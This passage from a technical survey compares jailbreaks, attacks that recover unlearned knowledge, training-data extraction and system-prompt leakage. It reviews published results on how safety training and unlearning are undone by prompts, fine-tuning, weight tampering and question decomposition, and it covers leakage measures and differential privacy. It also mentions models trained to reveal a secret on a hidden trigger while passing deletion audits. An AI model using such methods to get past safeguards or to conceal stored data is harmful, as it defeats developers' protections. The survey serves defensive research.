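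This seems to conflict with the 53.9% that Łucki and colleagues got from RMU with an optimized prefix. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* used their version of that attack along with other jailbreaks, and its best results against RMU were much weaker:

- On Zephyr-7B, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.4%.
- On Llama-3-8B, it rose from 25.0% to 28.1%.

The attacks were not generally weak, because they took a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with SimNPO from 26% to 60%.

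RMU may have resisted the attacks in these tests partly because it damaged the models' knowledge of the surrounding subject, leaving less for an attacker to recover. In the same paper, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on 100 harmless questions closely related to the hazardous ones fell from 100% to 26% after RMU, and Zephyr's fell from 98% to 47%. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Łucki and colleagues did recover the knowledge from an RMU version of Zephyr. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that searches for a prefix depend on their settings and on luck, so a failed search is weak evidence that no effective prefix exists. Automated rewriting, as in *REBEL*, has also recovered answers from models that looked safe when asked plain questions.

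A request to translate or reformat a system prompt often works where a direct request fails, so the prompt's secrecy has gaps too, but the cause is different. Serpa and colleagues class prompt leakage as a result of prompt injection, in which text with low authority displaces the developer's instructions. They attribute it to models that don't reliably follow the ranking of instructions. Incomplete deletion plays no part, so a model with nothing objectionable left in its weights could still print its system prompt. A model that always obeyed the developer over the user might still recite a memorized passage if the developer hadn't told it not to.

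### What it takes to bring the output back

Fine-tuning restores suppressed output more reliably than prompting. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran 11 attacks on 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with eight unlearning methods and saved at different stages of training. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model's weights or activations. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

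The gap was wide for representation rerouting, the method with the best overall score in that study. It reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28%, but the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. All the methods that had kept the model useful lost more than 30 points of their protection within 16 fine-tuning steps. Some of these runs trained on biology papers from the forget set, so part of the gain in accuracy could be new learning, although none used more than 128 examples. The TAR method limited accuracy to 36%, but the text its models wrote was often not fluent.

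Che and colleagues then attacked nine other versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. All of the safety-training methods were vulnerable to changes in the weights or activations. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in attack success among the unlearned models and 96% among the nine others. The researchers take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

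This is weaker evidence for a common cause than it appears. The researchers analyzed the two groups separately, so the three patterns behind unlearning attacks may differ from the three behind jailbreaks. The second group also has only nine models, and in many datasets that small, a few patterns would explain most of the variation.

The amount of fine-tuning needed also varies. Łucki and colleagues needed ten examples, but *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) found that 100 to 200 harmless examples barely affected refusals, while 1,000 weakened them substantially. One possible reason is that the models in the later paper had learned to refuse many kinds of requests, not just those about one topic.

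The form of the examples may matter as much as their number. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made Llama-2-7B forget the full names of invented authors from TOFU, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets. One set had other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The other had questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the forgotten questions. The second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names.

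That result may help explain why ten examples were enough for Łucki and colleagues. Their NPO and DPO models had learned from multiple-choice questions, and the ten examples were multiple-choice questions too.

The same paper compared two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, with two kinds of refusal training. The refusal-trained models stopped giving the names sooner, but recovered almost all of them within a few steps of fine-tuning. The unlearned models recovered fewer. Both direct comparisons found that NPO resists fine-tuning better than refusal training does. However, both used models of about seven billion parameters, and the difference may not hold in larger ones.

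For memorized text, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* provides evidence from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. It compared versions of the model on the same books, using plot summaries as prompts. It measured coverage, the share of a book's words that appeared in matching runs of at least five words across 100 attempts per excerpt.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
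| Chat model | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Chat model fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels | 49.7% to 80.3% |

A five-word match is a lenient test. In the paper's tests across authors, runs of five to nine words made up about three quarters of the coverage, so these percentages do not mean that the model recited most of each book in long passages. But all three versions were measured the same way, and the tested books were by authors other than Murakami. The fall and recovery therefore fit the idea that chat training hid memorized text without removing it.

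How much fine-tuning recovered depended on the training text. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale* with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, training on Virginia Woolf's novels recovered about as much of the book as training on Murakami's, while training on machine-written stories recovered very little. The paper's explanation is that Woolf's books were almost certainly in the models' original training data, so training on them again restores access to what the models had stored. By contrast, even training on everyday instructions and answers can weaken refusals. Weakening a model's habits as an assistant may be enough to get past a refusal, but recalling a book also requires something that triggers the stored text.

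Editing weights has no obvious use against a system prompt. Fine-tuning might make a model more likely to reveal the prompt, but the attacker would have to fine-tune the copy that receives it, and anyone who controls that copy can usually read the prompt directly.

### Which attacks are closest

Of the four attacks, jailbreaks and attacks on approximate unlearning are the most alike when the target is a stored fact. NPO, an unlearning method, uses the same loss as DPO, a preference-training method, but without the preferred reply. Both kinds of training leave knowledge in the weights, and the same attacks recover it. The similarity ends if developers retrain the model without the data, because the model then has no such knowledge to recover. The two attacks also differ when the model composes the refused answer rather than recalling it, because no forget set contains that answer.

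Extracting training data from chat models overlaps with jailbreaking because chat training conceals memorized passages. Two of the four commercial models that recited books needed a jailbreak first. But the other two complied with a plain request, and base models have no chat training to overcome, so those extractions exploit memorization alone. Extraction is closer to the recovery of unlearned knowledge in the kind of material it targets, which in both cases usually comes from identifiable training data. Leaving that data out before training would largely prevent both attacks.

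System prompt extraction has the least in common with the other three attacks. It most resembles jailbreaking, because both can succeed when a user's request overrides instructions or training that should take priority. But Nayan and colleagues caution that success at one does not establish success at the other.

Even when two attacks are closely related, a defense against one may not protect against the other. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (2026) used gradient ascent to make small Qwen models forget a secret. The secret became harder to extract, but the models' refusals deteriorated badly, in all six settings tested on the smallest model. Two other unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, did less damage to refusals. RMU did almost none, but it left the secret easy to detect. If unlearning and refusals depend on overlapping parts of a model, strengthening one can weaken the other.

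## Can leaked information be measured the same way in all four?

Attacks that work through different mechanisms could still share a common scale. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose one. They treat each attack as an attempt to learn something unknown, the target T, from what the model lets the attacker see, Z. The attacker may see only the text of a reply, or also token probabilities or the model's reasoning. Their measure is the mutual information

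I(Z;T) = average of log₂ [ p(z, t) / (p(z) · p(t)) ]

which is the average number of bits that one reply reveals about the target. For example, suppose a customer thinks it equally likely that the shop assistant's hidden prompt does or doesn't favor the house brand. A reply that settles the question reveals one bit. If the reply points to the right answer only 75% of the time, it reveals about 0.19 bits.

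Kaneko and Baldwin's central claim is that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε) / I queries. If so, doubling the leakage I would halve the minimum number of queries in any of these attacks, and a company could calculate the risk of showing users a model's reasoning. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, presents the measure as a ruler the field had been missing.

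### Three attacks on seven models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the idea on system prompts from a public collection, harmful requests from a standard jailbreak benchmark, and articles they had made the models unlearn from Wikibooks, a free textbook site. In the Wikibooks test, the attacker gave the model an article's title and tried to recover its full text. They call this a relearning attack, but it uses only prompts and doesn't change the weights. They did not test training-data extraction separately, although asking for an article word for word comes close to it.

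The seven models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4, all now old. The attacker saw the answer either alone or with token probabilities, the model's reasoning, or both. Two adaptive attacks, GCG and PAIR, used this information to improve the next query, while a fixed attack repeatedly paraphrased the original request. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries. The researchers counted a text as recovered if it was at least 80% similar to the original, and a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the reply.

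They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage on logarithmic scales, so a slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the queries. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. For the fixed attack they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, which makes sense because that attack ignores what the replies reveal. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only answers, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Making the models' output less random lowered the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries, again with slopes near −1.

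The paper lists GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 as targets for jailbreaks only, yet it gives slopes for them averaged over all three attacks. The Wikibooks test used only pages whose titles appeared once in the data, and models rarely memorize text that appears only a few times in their training data. The paper doesn't report whether the models could reproduce these pages before unlearning, so it is unclear how much there was to recover.

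The leakage figures are also only estimates. Kaneko and Baldwin trained neural networks to estimate I in three ways and kept the largest result. In theory, none of the three should exceed the true value. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that one of these methods can become exponentially noisier as the true value grows, and that estimators of this kind fail basic consistency checks. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) finds that another is noisy when the true value is large and the training batches are small. Both problems should be milder here, because leakage about a yes-or-no label can't exceed one bit. But keeping the largest of three noisy estimates favors whichever came out too high by chance.

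Kaneko and Baldwin call their estimate conservative because it is a lower bound on leakage. For a defender, though, the estimate is optimistic, because underestimating leakage means overestimating how many queries an attacker needs.

### The minimum for a long secret

The mathematics works best for a secret with many possible values. It relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how well anyone can guess a secret from partial information. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the reasoning behind it.

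Suppose the secret is one of K equally likely possibilities, so the attacker starts out missing log₂ K bits. At the end of the attack, the attacker's guess is wrong with probability at most ε. Learning whether the guess is right would supply at most one more bit. If it is wrong, identifying the true secret would take at most another log₂ K bits, but this happens no more than a fraction ε of the time. The attacker is therefore still missing at most 1 + ε log₂ K bits, and must have learned at least

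log₂ K − (1 + ε log₂ K) = (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1

If no reply reveals more than I bits, then N replies reveal at most N · I bits, so

N ≥ [ (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 ] / I

Recovering a 200-bit secret with a 10% failure rate takes at least (180 − 1) / 0.5 = 358 queries if each reply reveals half a bit.

Kaneko and Baldwin derive the same bound for hidden text. The bound also holds for adaptive attacks if I is the most information that any reply could reveal at any stage. Scarlett and Cevher warn that the adaptive case needs care, because possibilities that were equally likely at the start may no longer be equally likely after a few replies.

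An attacker who needs only a close match may need fewer queries. Scarlett and Cevher account for this by dividing K by the largest number of possible secrets that a single guess could match closely enough. If one guess could closely match up to 2⁴⁰ of the possible 200-bit secrets, the minimum falls from 358 queries to 286. This version of the bound suits Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment better, since they accepted 80% similarity.

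The bound is most useful when each reply can leak only a little, as when an attacker is limited to yes-or-no guesses about Serpa and colleagues' 16-character code. If each character could be any of 32 symbols, the code would hold 80 bits, and recovering it 90% of the time at one bit per query would take at least 71 queries. But an ordinary reply can contain an entire system prompt, and then the bound guarantees only that the attacker needs at least one query.

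Real prompts are also much more predictable than random characters. Kaneko and Baldwin set K to the number of possible strings of a given length, which overstates how much an attacker has to learn.

### Why the yes-or-no bound fails

The bound above is useless when there are only two possibilities, because the minimum it gives is below zero. Kaneko and Baldwin instead give log₂(1/ε) / I as the minimum for any kind of target, including a yes-or-no one.

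A simple example shows that this can't be right. Suppose the target is equally likely to be yes or no, and the model's reply is always the correct answer. The reply carries one bit, which is enough to identify the target, so a single query gives an error rate of zero. But the formula gives a minimum of log₂(100) / 1, or more than six queries, for an error rate of 1%.

The mistake is near the end of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that the attacker's remaining uncertainty must be less than log₂(1/ε) bits, and conclude that the attacker has learned at least that many. But the amount learned is the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty, and a yes-or-no target has at most one bit of initial uncertainty. Kaneko and Baldwin kept the theorem and proof in the version published at NeurIPS.

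Scarlett and Cevher's guide has the correct form for two equally likely answers, which gives

N ≥ [ 1 − H(ε) ] / I, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

At an error rate of 1%, this is about 0.92 / I, so one query can be enough when the reply is clear.

The original formula does give a sufficient number of queries if each reply is an independent clue. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, prove that log₂(1/ε) / I replies are then always enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question with an error rate of at most ε. Their result uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which equals I in this case. The smallest sufficient number is determined, up to constant factors, by a related quantity, the Hellinger divergence, according to *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024).

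If each reply points to the right answer 55% of the time, it reveals only 0.0072 bits. For an error rate of 1%, an attacker then needs at least 128 queries by the correct bound, and about 920 by Kaneko and Baldwin's formula. The formula is a reasonable rough guide here, but the paper is wrong to call its result a minimum, because an attacker who takes a majority vote needs roughly 540.

For long secrets, the formula is correct but very weak. In the 200-bit example, it gives a minimum of 7 queries instead of 358. Kaneko and Baldwin compare all three attacks with this formula, so we can learn little about hidden prompts or unlearned articles from the fact that no adaptive attack beat its minimum.

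### Learning a fact and causing an output

The theorem and the experiments also use T for different things. In the theorem, T is a fact that exists before the attack, such as the wording of a system prompt, and every reply gives some information about it. In the experiments, T is a label for whether the attack succeeded. For jailbreaks, the moderation filter computes this label from the reply, so the attacker has no existing fact to discover.

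If the text of the reply determines the label, token probabilities and reasoning can't add any information about the label. The true value of I then depends only on how often the attack succeeds. The label carries about 0.08 bits if 1% of attempts succeed and 0.47 bits if 10% do. The more successful attack also needs about a tenth as many queries, so leakage would rise as query counts fall even if the attacker inferred nothing from the replies. This could explain part of the inverse relationship for jailbreaks, but probably not all of it, since the fixed attack showed no such pattern.

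The success rate shows more directly how many attempts a jailbreak needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − s)^N. With a success rate of 10%, an attacker needs 44 attempts to bring that chance below 1%.

The success label also doesn't measure how much information the attacker gains. A pupil who finds out that the tutoring model would have answered learns at most one bit, and still doesn't know that 347 × 28 is 9,716.

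### Forbidden knowledge from permitted answers

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) separates the two goals. Its "security adversary" tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. Its "inferential adversary" tries to learn something forbidden, and can succeed even if every reply was allowed. For example, the pupil could ask for 300 × 28, 40 × 28 and 7 × 28 as practice problems, then add up the results. The pupil would then have the answer to the homework question without the tutoring model ever having given it.

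Glukhov and colleagues measure how much the attacker's belief in the forbidden answer has grown:

leakage = p(after) · log [ p(after) / p(before) ]

Here p is the probability the attacker assigns to the correct answer. The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%. Multiplying by p(after) makes the first count a hundred times as much as the second.

The expected leakage, averaged over the model's possible replies, resembles mutual information but counts only forbidden answers. It ignores any confidence the attacker gains in a permitted answer. It also excludes what the attacker already knew, because it starts from the attacker's earlier belief.

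The researchers tested this kind of attack by having a small model break a forbidden question into innocuous ones, put them to the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and combine the answers. They compared this decomposition attack with a version of PAIR, which keeps rewording the forbidden question until the target answers it. They used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP, all of which a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. The filter also screened the larger model's inputs and outputs during the attacks, which typically took six exchanges.

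| Attack | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Filter flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons and set off the filter less often. The difference in leakage was statistically significant in every comparison except chemistry with Mistral.

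PAIR was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it had to get a question past a filter already known to flag it. The measure also counts anything the small model worked out for itself by breaking up the question as coming from the larger model. Still, the experiment shows that a test can miss real leakage if it checks only whether each reply is permitted.

### Withholding answers at random

Glukhov and colleagues also define a standard for preventing this, which they call information censorship. A defense meets it if the expected leakage stays below a limit ε for every attacker in a specified group, whatever questions they ask. Like differential privacy, their proposed defense limits leakage through randomness. The system returns the model's real reply with probability

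t = min( ε / L, 1 )

and an empty reply otherwise. L is the largest expected leakage from a single uncensored reply, over all questions and all attackers in the group. If L is 2 bits and the limit is 0.1 bits, the system answers only 5% of the time.

An attacker can keep asking, and at 5% per attempt, it takes 20 attempts on average to get a real reply. Twenty queries at the limit of 0.1 bits each can leak the full 2 bits. In general, k queries can leak about k · ε bits, or more if the replies depend on one another in ways that the answer itself doesn't explain. The guarantee therefore means little unless the company also limits the number of queries. The result for many queries assumes that the attacker chooses all the questions in advance, but in the decomposition attack, the attacker chose the second round of questions after reading the answers to the first.

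This defense affects honest users just as much. If empty replies are worthless to them, they keep only a fraction t of the model's usefulness, or 5% in the example. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every defense that meets their standard. When an honest user wants information, the amount they can get from a reply is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the leakage limit ε
- whatever the user would still want to know after learning the answer to the forbidden question
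- whatever the reply reveals about permitted answers to that question

A parent checking the homework wants the same number that the pupil isn't supposed to get, so the second quantity is zero. A defense that hides the number from the pupil will largely hide it from the parent too, unless it can tell them apart. A defense can do much less harm to honest users when they and attackers want different information.

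Calculating L for a real model would be very hard because L covers every possible question and everything an attacker might already know. The paper's experiments test the attacks but not this defense.

### What a count of bits leaves out

Mutual information suits system prompts best, because the secret exists before the attacker's first query and doesn't change. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* treats the secret this way, defining its attack as a game in which an adversary infers a yes-or-no fact about the context from harmless replies. But counting queries to the victim's application can understate the attacker's effort. In that paper, the adversary queries the shared public model to learn how secrets affect its output before choosing a victim. Only the model's provider can see those early queries.

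Memorized passages and unlearned facts also exist before the attack, so in principle the same measure applies to them. But a minimum number of queries offers little protection if the attacker has downloaded the model and can query it without limit. The bounds assume that the model doesn't change, so they don't cover attackers who fine-tune it.

Refused answers are the hardest of the four to fit into a common measure. Glukhov and colleagues could measure leakage because each of their questions came with a short list of possible answers. A request for an essay or a program has too many acceptable answers to list, and researchers would have to decide which of them count as forbidden before they could measure leakage.

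The number of bits leaked is also a poor measure of harm. One bit can reveal whether a named patient has HIV, while leaking a page of a novel reveals far more information but may harm only the copyright holder. Glukhov and colleagues' measure partly addresses this by counting only forbidden answers, but it treats them all as equally bad.

Finally, mutual information counts information that the attacker can't use. If a model printed a strongly encrypted copy of a long system prompt, the reply would contain almost as many bits about the prompt as a plain copy, but nobody could read it without the key.

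## How far does differential privacy reach?

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when one person's record leaks completely. Differential privacy (DP) instead limits the worst case. It also comes with a proof, which refusal training and approximate unlearning lack. But the proof covers only some kinds of secret, and training with DP makes a model less knowledgeable.

### What the definition guarantees

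Suppose D is a training set and D′ is the same set with one record added or removed. Because training involves chance, either set could produce many different models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

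Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer trained on a certain record, which is odds of 1 to 99. If we ignore δ, anything the attacker learns from the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 2 that factor is about 7.4, so the attacker's estimate can rise to at most about 7%.

As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, later computation can't weaken the guarantee if it doesn't depend on the private data. The same limit therefore applies if an attacker jailbreaks the model, downloads its weights or fine-tunes it on unrelated text. Approximate unlearning has no such guarantee, and Łucki and colleagues undid much of it with ten harmless examples.

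The protection depends on what counts as one record, which might be a sentence, a document or everything a person has written. If a phone number appears in ten records that count separately, the simplest rule adds up their ε values. The factor then grows from e² to e²⁰, or about 485 million, and a 1% suspicion could become near certainty without breaking the guarantee. This extension to several records is called group privacy.

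The simple rule is somewhat too pessimistic. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) measures memorization by how much a record's presence in the training data raises a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of its correct next token. At ε = 2 and δ = 0, one copy can raise the score by at most 0.76. For two copies, the simple rule gives a limit of 0.96, while the paper's exact formula gives 0.86. For ten copies, the exact limit is above 0.9999, so the correction makes no practical difference.

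Che, Xu and Yuan also work out how DP limits extraction. Let κ be the attacker's chance of guessing a secret without the model. With δ = 0, the chance of success with the model is at most

min( e^ε · κ, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − κ) )

however many prompts the attacker tries. For a random six-digit code and a single guess, κ is one in a million, and at ε = 2 the limit is 7.4 in a million. For a yes-or-no medical fact with even odds, the limit is 93%. The same ε can therefore protect a password well and a diagnosis badly. The starting chance κ also includes anything the attacker could work out from the rest of the training data, so a secret that other documents give away gets little protection.

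### How DP-SGD trains a model

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), from Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would most improve the model's predictions. DP-SGD changes this procedure as follows:

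1. Draw a random batch of about B examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖g‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σ · C to the total for every weight.
5. Divide by B and use the result to update the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running account, from which the final ε is calculated.

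In one line, with N standing for standard random noise, the gradient that DP-SGD uses is

(1/B) · [ sum of clipped gradients + σ · C · N ]

Clipping caps each example's contribution to a step at C, and the noise hides contributions of that size. But if half a million examples all push a weight in the same direction, their contributions add up while the noise stays the same. The model can therefore learn what many examples have in common, even though the noise hides details that appear in only one.

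Differentially private training is harder for large models. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, but clipping limits the useful signal. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) calculate that a layer's noise-to-signal ratio grows with the square root of the network's width, so a network four times as wide has twice the ratio. They derive training settings that compensate for this, but the only language model in their experiments was GPT-2.

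### VaultGemma and the price of private pretraining

Google's VaultGemma is the main test of DP on a whole language model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) pretrained the 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with DP-SGD, in batches of about 518,000 sequences. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

To test for memorization, the researchers took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the sample's next 50. They found no exact or near matches. Every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison, all trained without differential privacy, had memorized a detectable amount.

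The guarantee applies to each training sequence separately, so it is weaker for text that is repeated or long. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For a short document with seven copies, the simple rule gives a factor of e¹⁴, or 1.2 million. Long documents also span several sequences, and a novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 of them. By the standard conversion, δ passes 1 at thirteen sequences, and from that point the definition rules nothing out. VaultGemma's guarantee therefore doesn't protect a novel as a whole, although the memorization test found no sign that the model reproduces its training text.

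Private training greatly reduced VaultGemma's knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 39.1, compared with 61.0 for Gemma 3 1B and 47.9 for the 2019 model GPT-2. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

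VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model pretrained entirely with DP. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still presented it as the evidence that DP works at production scale. The model's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), advises developers who train with DP to use a much smaller model and much larger batches than they would without it, whereas developers usually make a model more capable by making it larger.

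A model that fails to learn a fact might decline to answer or make something up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then used another model to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. They supported 39.1% of GPT-2 XL's, even though that model predates all of the articles.

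The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on articles about AI that were too recent for its original training data. The real articles supported 37.7% of the model's claims when it was fine-tuned without DP, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% for the model before fine-tuning. DP also made the models spread their probability over more next tokens. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that some of this probability goes to false statements, which would explain why the models invent facts.

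In a smaller experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes through the data. Without DP, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. There were only five facts at each frequency, and the noise matters less in the huge batches Google used, so these thresholds don't apply directly to a model like VaultGemma. But the results show that DP can prevent a model from learning common facts as well as rare ones.

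### What planted secrets reveal

Researchers often test private training by planting made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data and then trying to recover them. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested small networks with canaries such as "The random number is 281265017". Its measure, exposure, compares the model's probability for the planted number with its probabilities for all the other numbers that could have filled the gap. Exposure is about 1 when the planted number is no more likely than the rest. Without DP, exposure reached 31 and a search recovered the canary. In seven models trained with DP, exposure stayed between 1.1 and 3.6 and the search failed, even at ε = 1 billion, which guarantees no privacy.

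Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran a larger version of this test in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models on data that contained 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each address or number and tried to get the model to complete it. To separate the effects of clipping and noise, they also trained versions with clipping but no noise. The table gives the number of successful extractions out of 2,400 attempts per model, and the model's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing on MNLI scores about 33%.

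| Model | Extracted, ordinary training | Extracted, clipping only | Extracted, DP at ε = 5 | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DP at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 831 | 364 | 0 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,096 | 691 | 0 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 175 | 218 | 0 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 129 | 109 | 0 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Differential privacy stopped every extraction, but VaultGemma's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Clipping alone did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but its protection was unreliable. With clipping, the LLaMA model revealed almost none of the secrets that appeared ten times but all of those that appeared fifty times.

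The zeros for frequently repeated secrets are much better than the proof guarantees. For a secret that appears in 50 examples, ε = 5 gives a factor of e²⁵⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. Like the 2018 result, this suggests that clipping and noise together suppress memorization much more than the theory guarantees. But only the theoretical guarantee covers attacks nobody has tried yet. Noor and colleagues tried only the model's most likely completion and ten random samples per secret, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack might find more.

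VaultGemma's results also show that a privacy guarantee for one stage of training doesn't cover another. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times, because its guarantee covers only the pretraining data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues likewise warn that private fine-tuning does nothing about text a model has already memorized in pretraining, so calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

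### Private training against the four attacks

DP training is best suited to preventing the extraction of training data. If a customer's account number appears in one record, DP limits what any attacker can learn about it, even an attacker who has the model's weights. This protection weakens as the number appears in more records, so developers still need to remove duplicates. DP also does little to protect a famous book that many websites quote. Near access-freeness, a guarantee designed for copyright, compares the model with one that had no access to the work.

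DP also makes unlearning a single record nearly unnecessary. Approximate unlearning requires the model to be close to one trained without the record, and a DP model already is, to within ε and δ. A developer who receives a deletion request could therefore leave the model unchanged and still meet that definition. This would also defeat the attack by Wu and colleagues, which compares a model before and after a deletion, because there would be no second model. The argument weakens as requests accumulate, since removing a hundred records requires group privacy.

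A proof is especially valuable here because tests of deletion can miss information that a model still holds. Che, Xu and Yuan show that a model can reproduce a secret word for word in response to a special trigger and still pass every test based on how well it predicts the secret in its original context. They fine-tuned models to do this, and the models passed the usual audits. Someone has to plant the trigger on purpose, so this is a danger mainly when the party that trained the model can't be trusted.

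DP is little help to developers who want a model to forget a whole subject. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply information that appears in many. The hazardous biology in the WMDP benchmark comes from scientific papers with overlapping content, and much of *Harry Potter* also appears in summaries and reviews. DP is designed to let a model learn what such documents have in common. Noise strong enough to keep the subject out will also keep out harmless knowledge that is just as common.

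DP is unrelated to whether a model should refuse a request. The tutoring model can answer 347 × 28 because it learned to multiply from a huge number of examples, and no single example matters much. Training it with DP might make it worse at arithmetic, but it would then be just as bad at the problems it is supposed to explain.

DP training doesn't cover system prompts either, so VaultGemma could repeat its system prompt in full without violating its privacy guarantee. Protecting a prompt would require applying DP while the model generates its reply.

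### Privacy for text in the context window

*DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) applies DP at that stage. The method is meant to let a model paraphrase documents that contain private details, such as medical notes, without revealing those details. Someone first marks the sensitive text and sorts it into groups, such as names and dates.

For each new token, DP-Fusion runs the model once with all the marked text blanked out, which gives the public probabilities q. It also runs the model once for each group, with only that group restored, which gives the private probabilities p. For each group, it then forms the mixture

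λ · p + (1 − λ) · q

with the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the mixture within a set distance of q. It averages the mixtures for all the groups, picks a token at random from the result, adds it to the text and starts again. The distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2. For a mixture r, this is log Σ r(y)² / q(y), summed over all possible tokens y, and the limit also applies with r and q swapped.

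Suppose a surname is the only marked text, and the model would write it next with a probability of 90% with the name in its input and 1% without it. With a distance limit of 0.1, λ is about 0.04, so the probability of writing the surname rises from 1% to about 4%. Where the two sets of probabilities nearly agree, λ can be 1 and the model writes as usual.

The researchers tested DP-Fusion on European court cases, with an attacker who had to pick the hidden details from five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Their strongest attack succeeded 62.7% of the time when the model paraphrased the full document, 27.7% when they deleted the sensitive text before paraphrasing, and 26.0% to 29.3% with DP-Fusion. DP-Fusion's paraphrases fitted the original only slightly better than those made after deletion. On medical reports, where more than half of the text was sensitive, DP-Fusion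 preserved much more of the content than deletion at a similar level of risk.

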